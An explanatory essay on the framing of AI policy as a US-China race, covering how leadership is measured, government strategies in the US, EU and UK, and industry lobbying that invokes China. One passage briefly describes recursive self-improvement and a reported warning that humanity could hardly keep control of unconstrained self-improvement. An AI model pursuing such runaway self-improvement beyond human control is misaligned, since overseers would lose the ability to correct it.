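# The goal of leading in AI: national power, business interest and shared welfare

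## What does it mean to lead in AI?

Governments and companies often describe artificial intelligence (AI) policy as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China. *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's national strategy of July 2025, begins with the sentence "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Dominance could mean at least six things: building the best models, owning the most computing power, using AI most widely at home, winning the largest share of foreign markets, gaining a military advantage, or setting the rules that other countries follow.

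The administration wants nearly all of these at once. On the same page it asks for the most powerful systems, the most creative uses of them, far more electricity and chip manufacturing, more AI in the Department of Defense, and the spread of American systems and standards abroad. In the plan's longer introduction, which researchers at a Washington think tank annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration connects these goals by predicting that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. But a country can lead at one of these steps without leading at the next.

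Leadership framing describes AI policy as a contest whose main goal is to be ahead of rival countries. The race narrative is a stronger form of this framing, in which the contest has a finish line and the winner takes a lasting prize. Trump expressed the race narrative in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down. He said "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

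On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Lead the World in SI" now heads the administration's priorities in the menu above *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026), a White House release about a chip factory in Arizona. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". An official who talks of leading in SI may mean no more than leading in AI, though developers usually keep "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

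### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

The United States leads most clearly in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers need to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, draws on customs records and estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI also expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia. But even this lead depends on foreign manufacturing. Stanford HAI (2026) counted 5,427 data centres in the United States and found that a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips inside them.

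The United States leads China by much more in AI investment than in the performance of its frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, put American private investment in AI at 23 times China's. Yet in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences, and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. Arena scores work roughly like chess ratings, so a difference of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. Developers in both countries have released stronger models since. Other tests show a larger gap. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Chan (2026) judged that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more" across tests of reasoning,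 coding and long tasks.

China is ahead on other measures. It added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, according to Chan, while American AI companies complain of an energy bottleneck. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, developers now download Chinese models more often than American ones. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such models. But American companies earn more. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Which country has the larger share of the world market therefore depends on whether one counts downloads or revenue. Both measures are rough, since they mix home and foreign customers and a download does not prove that anyone uses the model.

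The AI stack is the industry's term for the layers that an AI service needs: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Neither country leads at every layer on these figures. Talent is hard to assign to a country. China produces far more of the researchers who publish at a top AI conference, according to an analysis that Time cites, but many of them work in the United States.

Domestic use of AI is harder to compare. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, public services and households, leaves no customs records, so analysts often rely on surveys in which companies report on themselves. National rankings that combine everything into one score have the same problem. Chatham House, a London think tank, pointed out in 2023 that one well-known index gave ten indicators equal weight, so publishing an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use.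 The results can look odd. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, cites a 2024 index of government readiness that placed China 23rd in the world and a count of notable models that placed it second, with 15 to America's 61.

There is no public measure of military advantage in AI. He and Heeks quote the Pentagon's wish for "decisive superiority on the battlefield" and describe the Chinese army's turn towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare", but these are aims and don't show who is ahead. A military lead is also becoming difficult to separate from a commercial one, because commercial AI firms now work so closely with defence ministries, a trend Chatham House (2026) calls "patriotic tech". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubts that the two countries leading in frontier models will necessarily gain the most from AI economically.

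### How a frame works

An honest speaker could use these figures to present the United States as far ahead, barely ahead or behind. Communication scholars call this framing. Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In his account, frames can define a problem, identify its cause, convey a moral judgment and propose a remedy. American news reports during the Cold War could do all four at once by presenting a foreign civil war as a problem, tracing it to communist rebels, condemning atheistic aggression and commending American support for the other side.

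Entman's best-known evidence that framing changes decisions is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they said the first programme would certainly "save" 200 people and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the first. When they described the same programmes by their deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22% chose the first. Entman also recognised that readers with firm views can reject a frame, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it persuaded anybody.

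The main alternative to the race narrative treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, such a technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The two views differ on each of Entman's four functions of framing.

| Function | Race narrative | General-purpose-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | A rival country may get ahead | Firms, public services and households use AI too little or badly |
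| Naming the cause | The rival's investment and copying; rules and shortages that slow developers at home | Missing skills, low trust, unclear standards, organisations that have not adapted |
| Judging it | Coming second endangers security, prosperity and national values | Benefits that never reach people are a waste, whoever invented the technology |
| Proposing a remedy | Faster frontier development, more compute, lighter regulation, export controls | Training, standards, infrastructure and help with adoption |

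Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. In AI, these are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Someone who sees AI as a race may also favour preemption, believing that fifty sets of state rules would slow American developers down. Preemption means that a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject.

Few governments hold only one of these views. The full title of the Trump administration's Action Plan begins *Winning the Race*, but in the body of the plan, reproduced in AGORA's policy archive as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration says the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations. It blames distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards, which is a diagnosis that belongs in the right-hand column.

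What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman's example is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when political leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Hardly any proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, and few citizens pressed for it. In 2023 Chatham House had a similar worry about AI, that people who assume there is a race will argue about how to run it and leave little room for asking whether winning would be good for everyone. The other frame leaves things out too. An economist who watches only adoption by hospitals and factories could miss a hostile army using the same models.

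The choice of noun matters too. "Race" and "competition" can describe commercial rivalry. According to He and Heeks, "arms race" and "cold war" present the other country as a threat so serious that it seems to justify exceptional measures, and "cold war" adds military imagery and a comparison with the Soviet Union. They also report the case for taking the security reading seriously, which is that most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses and that software is harder to contain within borders than missiles.

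### Hegemony, shared welfare and two kinds of gain

Hegemony is one state's predominance over others, including the power to set the rules they live by. Shared welfare means benefits that reach the general population at home and abroad, after subtracting the harms. AI could lead to either, both or neither, because hegemony is about who holds power and shared welfare is about who gains, though critics of the race narrative sometimes present them as a choice.

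A dominant state may share what it has, and some theorists argue that the world needs such a state to supply public goods. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes a case in which generosity also served the giver's interests. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power. The speech prepared the way for the International Atomic Energy Agency, improved America's reputation and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Cooperation can also achieve very little. The United Nations Human Rights Council has passed a resolution on human rights on the internet six times since 2012, which Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, considers a "feel-good" statement. Meanwhile, China built a system of online censorship and surveillance and exported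 the tools. Two governments could likewise sign an AI agreement that mostly protects their own companies.

A national lead in AI also doesn't determine who benefits within the country. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so America's lead in compute belongs first to these companies.

Much of the disagreement over the goal of leading is about whether a country should seek absolute gains, which make it better off than it was, or relative gains, which put it further ahead of others. Suppose that countries A and B each have an income of 100. If A sells B its best chips, A's income rises to 120 and B's to 125. If A refuses, A's income rises to 110 and B's to only 102. A should sell if it seeks absolute gains, because 120 is more than 110, but refuse if it seeks relative gains, because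 it would then finish 8 ahead of B instead of 5 behind.

A's government may refuse because it fears that a richer B will build a stronger army and extract concessions, and not out of spite. If A expects falling behind to cost it more than 10 later, refusing is the better choice even for a government that cares only about its own citizens' income. People who believe in a lasting prize think this cost is enormous, while those who expect leads to be brief, or hard to turn into coercion, think it is small. For anyone concerned with shared welfare, it also matters that A and B together have 245 if they trade and 212 if they do not, although these totals do not show which of their citizens receive the money or what harm comes with it.

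### Three models of the contest

Drexel's June 2026 essay in the online publication AI Frontiers distinguishes three ideas of how competition between the United States and China will shape the values that AI carries. Each also implies a different meaning of being ahead.

The most familiar model of leadership in AI is breakaway dominance, in which the country that masters AI first gains a general advantage in power. Its culture and institutions spread as a by-product, much as British law and language spread through the power Britain gained from the industrial revolution. This requires a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The route usually proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, so that a small head start keeps growing. Under this model, the measures to watch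 are compute and the quality of the best systems.

Drexel thinks such a breakaway is unlikely because Chinese developers trail by only months and many researchers have come to doubt runaway improvement. The essay draws a parallel with the atomic bomb, on which the American monopoly lasted four years from 1945. That example shows that a rival can catch up with a weapon, but an atomic bomb does not help design the next one, as AI would under recursive self-improvement. Some people in the industry take the prospect seriously. Giella reported in December 2026 that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that humanity could hardly keep control of unconstrained self-improvement.

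In a second model, encoded values, the contest is for customers rather than research advances. Designers build moral choices into a technology, and those who adopt it import those choices. Drexel gives the example of Roman aqueducts, which supplied public fountains first, then baths, and private houses last. Chinese regulators require frontier systems to "uphold core socialist values". If this is how influence works, a cheap AI model that half the world runs could matter more than a slightly better one that few can afford, an outcome Drexel fears. However, the essay's own history of the internet is evidence against this account of influence. American engineers designed the network to resist central control, but the Chinese state turned it into an instrument of control. Users of open-weight AI models can retrain them, which should make the original values even easier to remove.

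Strategic diplomacy, which Drexel also calls "emergent control regimes", is based on the observation that rivals sometimes jointly limit a dangerous technology because doing so makes each of them safer. In 1945 hardly anyone could have foreseen the treaties, inspections and test bans that the United States and the Soviet Union later supported. Drexel sees openings for similar rules on autonomous weapons and on gene editing with AI. Other advocates speak of global stability, but Drexel is more interested in the advantage gained by whichever country writes the rules, and notes that limits on the number of nuclear weapons let the United States pursue better ones at lower cost. Drexel expects each of the three models to apply in some areas, with a defensible breakthrough in one field and a negotiated limit in another, and recommends that Washington focus less on defensible breakthroughs.

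## How do governments describe the contest, and what do they say it is for?

American officials of both parties have wanted the United States to lead in AI, sometimes for different reasons. In 2021 a government commission wanted a lead chiefly to defend the country and protect democracy. In December 2025 President Trump wrote that leadership would promote "dominance across many domains", which comes close to wanting a lead for its own sake. The European Union and Britain also want to lead, but in a more modest sense.

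### From a Russian classroom to the chip controls

The best-known sentence about the contest comes from Russian President Vladimir Putin, who told pupils in a televised "open lesson" for the start of the school year on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He named no rival and called AI the future of all humankind. According to the Associated Press' *Putin* (2017), he also said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. Gant News quoted his offer to share Russian AI with the world, as Russia does with nuclear technology, though a country that is not ahead gives up little by making such an offer. In context, the sentence is a warning about monopoly, but quoted alone it sounds like an ambition. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some "more excitable outlets"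 had turned it into a Russian plan for world conquest.

Putin's opening remarks that day show what he wanted from technology in general. In the Kremlin's transcript, *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he urged the pupils to outdo Russia's competitors, whom he distinguished from its enemies, so that the country would keep its sovereignty and later generations would have better lives.

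In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the fullest American case for winning the AI contest. Congress had set up the commission in 2018. Its 15 members were technologists, executives, academics and security specialists, and its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission's *Final Report* (2021) treats China as the rival, and the commissioners thought China could overtake the United States within a decade. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and already the leader in some applications.

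To the commissioners, leading meant having the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready to use AI by 2025, attracting more of the world's AI talent, and keeping American chips at least two generations ahead of China's. Each generation is an advance in the manufacturing process that usually takes chipmakers two or three years. The commissioners expected the government to pay for much of this. They wanted federal spending on non-military AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and Schmidt and Work foresaw total federal spending of hundreds of billions of dollars.

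In return the commissioners promised security and prosperity for Americans and scientific advances "for the benefit of all humanity". They did not want to compete over everything. Schmidt and Work proposed racing "together with partners" towards goals such as new vaccines. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission saw no need to end joint research with China or stop all trade in technology. The commissioners also wanted Russia and China to commit, as the United States had, to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

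They wrote that the contest was "not like the space race to the moon", a comparison politicians like, and that AI was no single breakthrough. They thought even electricity was an inadequate comparison, though they borrowed Thomas Edison's description of it. But they believed that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. That view is close to the race narrative, although they named no finish line.

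The Intercept (2019) had already complained that admirers of the space race forgot the nuclear missiles that came with it, and that victory over China was "completely undefined". For chips, at least, the commission set a measurable goal of a two-generation lead.

Eighteen months later the Biden administration abandoned that answer. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke in September 2022 at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's successor. In his *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he dropped the old "sliding scale", under which the United States had to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", and said it should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. A policy of keeping a fixed gap can succeed even if Chinese chips improve as fast as American ones, but when the goal is the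 largest possible lead, every Chinese improvement counts as a loss and no lead is large enough.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It argued that China used such technology to build advanced weapons and commit human rights abuses.

Sullivan did not want an unlimited conflict. He later told the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* that the Biden approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry through intensive diplomacy. After leaving office, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" to prevail. The Intercept had made much the same complaint before he took office.

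### Dominance and a golden age

Within days of returning to office, Trump changed both the goal of US AI policy and the obstacles it was meant to remove. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 23 January, made it national policy to keep and extend the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, a more competitive economy and the nation's security. Trump also promised a brighter future for all Americans. The order gives a legal definition of AI but does not define dominance, and it does not mention China or any other rival. The barriers Trump wanted to remove were policies that US agencies had adopted under Biden's 2023 order on safe AI.

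Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments in Paris on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In these *Remarks* (2025) he described leadership in commercial terms, saying that American technology should remain the "gold standard" and that America should be the partner other countries choose. He also promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States, with American chips. Vance claimed that the country already had every component of the AI stack, but his list included chip design and not chip manufacturing, most of which happens in Taiwan.

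Vance warned that buying cheap, subsidised technology such as 5G equipment from "authoritarian regimes" meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He also blamed the European Union's privacy and content rules for burdening American companies. He said American workers would receive higher wages, better benefits and safer communities, and that AI would "never replace human beings". More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). The United States and Britain did not, so the split was not between democracies and authoritarian states.

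*America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 combines the goal of dominance in Trump's order with Vance's promises to workers. The three officials who signed its introduction made the comparison that the 2021 commission had rejected, writing that "Just like we won the space race", America and its allies must win this one. The space race had an obvious finish line, the first Moon landing, but the plan has no equivalent. It describes being ahead in AI "ecosystems", standards and exports, and a country can lose a lead in any of these the year after winning it.

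According to the three officials, victory would bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". They said that building data centres and power supplies would create well-paid jobs, and that breakthroughs in medicine and manufacturing would raise living standards for "all Americans". They also expected AI to complement people's work, not replace it. However, in the chapter on workers, the administration plans to retrain people whose jobs AI displaces and to set up a research centre to study the effects on employment. It also plans courses in using AI and tax-free reimbursement when employers pay for them. These are sensible preparations, but they suggest that officials did not fully trust their prediction that AI would not replace workers. The officials set no target for wages or for how widely to spread the gains, so it is hard to know what would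 count as breaking the promise.

In the online summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, allies share in the victory mainly as customers for American systems. The administration hopes to turn its present advantage into "an enduring global alliance" that runs on those systems, while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment.

In January 2025 Trump wanted dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing. By December he was presenting dominance as one of the goals of leading in AI. He opened the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order directed at state AI laws, by declaring that leadership in AI would promote national and economic security "and dominance across many domains". The opening sentence did not mention human flourishing, but this was only one sentence, and in June 2026 the White House's AI website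 still promised "human flourishing" and a new golden age once "our Nation" had won.

Other officials have made the contest sound more like a struggle between good and evil. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast the two countries in those roles at a discussion of export controls in June. Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race". Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead.

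Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026 in response to American companies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had just asked for a joint slowdown and negotiations with China, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported that Trump called their concerns "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. In Paris, Vance had voiced the same suspicion of big companies.

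The exact words of Trump's remark are uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins with AI wins". Winning *with* AI might mean using it better than others do, while winning AI suggests that the technology is itself the prize. Trump probably did not intend the distinction. He also said that "we can put guardrails" on AI, even as he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that would never arrive. He did not say in either version what the winner would win or who would share it.

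The official change of name to "Super Intelligence" later that month did not clarify what there was to win. The talk of winning has not ruled out diplomacy. Liu and Widder noted in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in November for further talks on AI.

### Leadership with other purposes

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025 to make the EU a global leader in AI. Two months earlier, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told the Paris summit that the race was far from over. The Commission speaks of a race, but it also wants AI to be trustworthy and European industry to use it. Much of the plan concerns computing centres for researchers and start-ups, access to data, training, and help for companies that must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Only about one in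 seven European companies was using AI at the time.

The Commission treats dependence on foreign technology as a danger, and in AI most of that technology is American. The European and American plans therefore conflict, even though both governments speak of partnership. If Europe built its AI on American technology, as Vance proposed, the US government would count that as American leadership, but Europe would still have the dependence that the Commission wants to reduce.

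British ministers have used even stronger language, though their ambition is smaller. When Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, he promised to "win the global race". Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, argued that Britain should be an "AI maker" and not an "AI taker", meaning that it needed some strong companies of its own at important layers of the stack, both for the income and for a say in how AI develops. The government promised the public economic growth and better public services. Britain could achieve these aims without other countries falling behind.

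### The case officials make

American officials give three main reasons for wanting a lead, and each calls for a different kind of lead.

The 2021 commission expected drone swarms, missiles and AI-assisted hackers to attack too fast for human defenders, and concluded that a country without AI of its own could not protect itself. This is a strong argument for adopting AI in defence but a weaker one for dominance, because a defender needs systems good enough to stop an attack, which may or may not be the best in the world. The case for a lead is stronger where an attacker's first success could be decisive. The commissioners feared that the United States could lose its military advantage within ten years, and nobody could be sure in advance how small a lead would be safe.

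The argument about authoritarian use starts from China's surveillance of its own population, which Schmidt and Work called "a chilling precedent". An American lead can do little about how the Chinese police use the technology they already have, but it could affect which systems other governments buy, and chip controls could limit what Chinese agencies build next. The argument also assumes that American AI will reflect better values. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but also that Google's Gemini would not answer questions about the Israeli prime minister. The refusals differ in that Google was following its own policy, while Chinese developers answer to state censors. But the commissioners themselves did not take American good conduct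 for granted, and wanted privacy protection, independent oversight and a means of redress for people harmed by the government's own AI.

The commission's best evidence on economic security was that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a recent shortage of much simpler chips had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and that a blockade would cost far more. The remedy is to build factories in safer places. The United States could have the best AI models in the world and still be exposed to this danger, as it was in 2021.

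### How the language spread

Race language was rare before these documents. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding found in 2018 that a Google search for "AI arms race" returned more than 50,000 results, compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. The increase is too large to dismiss, although search counts are unreliable and articles about AI were multiplying in general. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, followed the phrase from 2017 to 2023. They say it began with technology leaders such as Schmidt, spread to politicians, and grew from "a sporadic talking point" into the settled position of bodies that bring together government, the military and industry.

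*Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article in *Big Data & Society*, examines what this language implies. It draws on American press coverage collected through daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023, and argues that commentators often describe a rivalry between two states as a clash of civilisations. For example, an Air Force general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because the United States is "a Judeo-Christian society", and a journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius.

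The article compares this with American fears of Japan in the 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers seemed about to overtake American ones. In 1982, while Detroit's carmakers were laying off workers, two men there beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death and blamed him for the lost jobs. According to the article, the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, showed a similar confusion between a foreign government and an ethnic group. MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the campaign's defendants were of Chinese heritage. A high share is not surprising in a campaign about China, but the magazine also found that prosecutors had widened it from espionage to almost any case with a Chinese connection.

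Japan, unlike China, was a democracy and an American ally, so it threatened sales and jobs but not security. China is a military rival, and the study accepts that criticism of its authoritarian government is legitimate. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how Americans express their fear than of whether it is justified. The study also covers only articles its author chose, so it cannot show how common such language is.

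Liu and Widder examined how American and Chinese officials interpreted the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had trained the model on chips that the American company Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with export controls. American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed strengthening, while China's state news agency treated them as a failed blockade and a reason for Chinese firms to rely on themselves. Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then point to the results as proof of the race. Such a cycle could form just as easily whether the rivalry is real or imaginary. The two publics were less absorbed in the contest than their governments. On the American site Reddit, users connected the chips with Nvidia's share price, while engineers on the Chinese site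 Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

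## What have AI companies asked for in the name of leadership?

AI companies and their investors have cited the contest with China when asking for weaker state laws, bigger defence budgets and free use of copyrighted work. They have also cited it to argue both for and against restrictions on chip exports. Some critics conclude that the race narrative is mainly a sales pitch. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026, makes this case most fully. It draws on its writer's then-forthcoming study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

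The author grants that some people who talk of a race are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and so does not simply accuse companies of lying. Comparing what companies asked for with what they got can test whether they gain from talking about a race. It is much harder to show that they talk this way because they gain from it, and even a company that did so cynically could be right about China.

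### From face recognition to copyright

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Congress record, Zuckerberg suggested that companies explain more clearly how they use data and that users have complete control over what they share. He then said that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that the law still had to let American companies innovate "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer quotes the warning without his support for special consent, which makes Zuckerberg sound more hostile to regulation than he was at that moment.

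His notes, legible in press photographs, were blunter. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* gives his prepared reply to any proposal to split up Facebook as "break up strengthens Chinese companies". This was a new worry for Zuckerberg, who had spent years courting the Chinese government in the hope of bringing Facebook to China. The argument doesn't seem to have won him anything that day. The next senator to speak, Maria Cantwell, ignored it and asked whether he knew who Palantir was.

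By March 2025, Trump had made "global AI dominance" national policy and the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, so anyone who wanted something had good reason to present it as a way for America to lead. OpenAI and Google both submitted suggestions on 13 March. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, began the company's submission by quoting Trump's order without the word "AI", which changed the stated policy to "global dominance".

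Lehane made five groups of requests and tied them all to China. Google asked for much the same things in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), but mentioned China only in a passage about patents. Google feared that foreign owners could use patents to obstruct American developers.

| Request | OpenAI's reason | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|
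| Federal rules that override state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones | A patchwork of state laws slows development |
| Export rules that help American sales | As much of the world as possible should build on American AI, with China shut out | Biden's last export rules burden American cloud companies |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the material anyway | Training advances science and does rights holders little harm |
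| More power and data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs | A shortage of new energy is the main constraint |
| More government use of AI | China has ambitious targets for its own government | Better value for taxpayers and a more open market |

The argument for these requests evidently does not depend on China. Google still wrote of a "global AI competition" and wanted America to keep its lead, but it mostly defended each request on its own merits.

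The difference is clearest on copyright. American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, which is called fair use, and both companies wanted the government to protect fair use for AI training. Google argued that exceptions of this kind spare developers "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations". Lehane called the question a matter of national security, arguing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like and American companies lose fair use.

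Lehane was right that an American court cannot easily stop a developer in Hangzhou from training on an American novel. But an American company that lost fair use could still pay for the novel. The choice is largely between free and paid data, and Lehane gave no estimate of what licences would cost or how much the expense would slow American developers. Whatever OpenAI saved would be income that writers and publishers, many of them American, did not receive.

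Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He proposed that companies that volunteered to work with the federal government receive protection from liability, including under state rules on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI would then have fewer rules to follow and a lower risk of being sued.

Some of the letter was openly commercial. Lehane wanted export policy to consider the "Total Addressable Market", a business term for all the customers a company might reach, and defined it as the whole world except China and its few allies. Lehane also suggested waiving environmental review for AI infrastructure on national-security grounds and giving data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers, which would presumably make other turbine buyers wait longer.

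A few requests would help the two companies mainly against American rivals rather than Chinese ones. Lehane proposed faster security approval for government suppliers, and one possible criterion was having their own AI model in the top 20 on a recognised test. OpenAI could easily meet that criterion, unlike most start-ups. Google wanted policies against "anticompetitive licensing and bundling" in government computing, a complaint about other suppliers to the US government.

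The Action Plan of July 2025 gave both companies much of what they wanted. The administration set out to discourage state AI laws, speed up the building of data centres and buy more AI, but the plan did not cover copyright. In October, OpenAI (2025) told officials it was pleased that the plan recognised how far America's lead depends on chips, data, talent and energy. But before either company wrote its letter, Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office and Vance had attacked regulation in Paris, so the companies may have been telling the administration what it already thought. The administration also could not deliver everything on its own, because overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

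### Contracts, campaigns and appointments

Companies that sell to the armed forces have a more direct interest in talk of an AI arms race. Palantir supplies AI systems to militaries, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI before moving to Meta, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He presumably meant government spending, since American companies invest so much more than Chinese ones that the claim is very unlikely to be true of total spending. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

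According to Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million agreement in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though that figure is a ceiling and not what the Pentagon has spent. Scale AI's agreement came more than two years before Wang's advertisement, so it can't have resulted from it. But the Pentagon does pay both companies, which have warned of an AI war, to help it prepare for one.

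Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, mostly wanted governments not to interfere. It paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies the firm invests in stood to avoid the cost of complying if the bill failed, and the governor vetoed it.

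In August 2025 the firm joined Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in launching Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million, and its founders promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs focused on state politics. It also funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran television advertisements about the race. The group's chief executive argues that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. This spending shows how much the donors want certain policies, but it is poor evidence of whether they believe what the advertisements say about China.

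Several officials who receive the industry's requests came from it. Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks, who had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon, both signed the introduction to the Action Plan. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vance once worked for an investment firm of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, who later gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign.

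Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, together about 2.5% of the $239 million it raised. The appointments probably matter more than the donations, because officials who already share a company's outlook need little persuading.

Private money also supported the tougher chip policy of the Biden years, but much of it came from a foundation, Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs. It funded two research organisations that helped shape the administration's thinking on AI and China, and fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation had no chips to sell, but it did have ties to the AI industry. It had once given OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder,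 as the article discloses.

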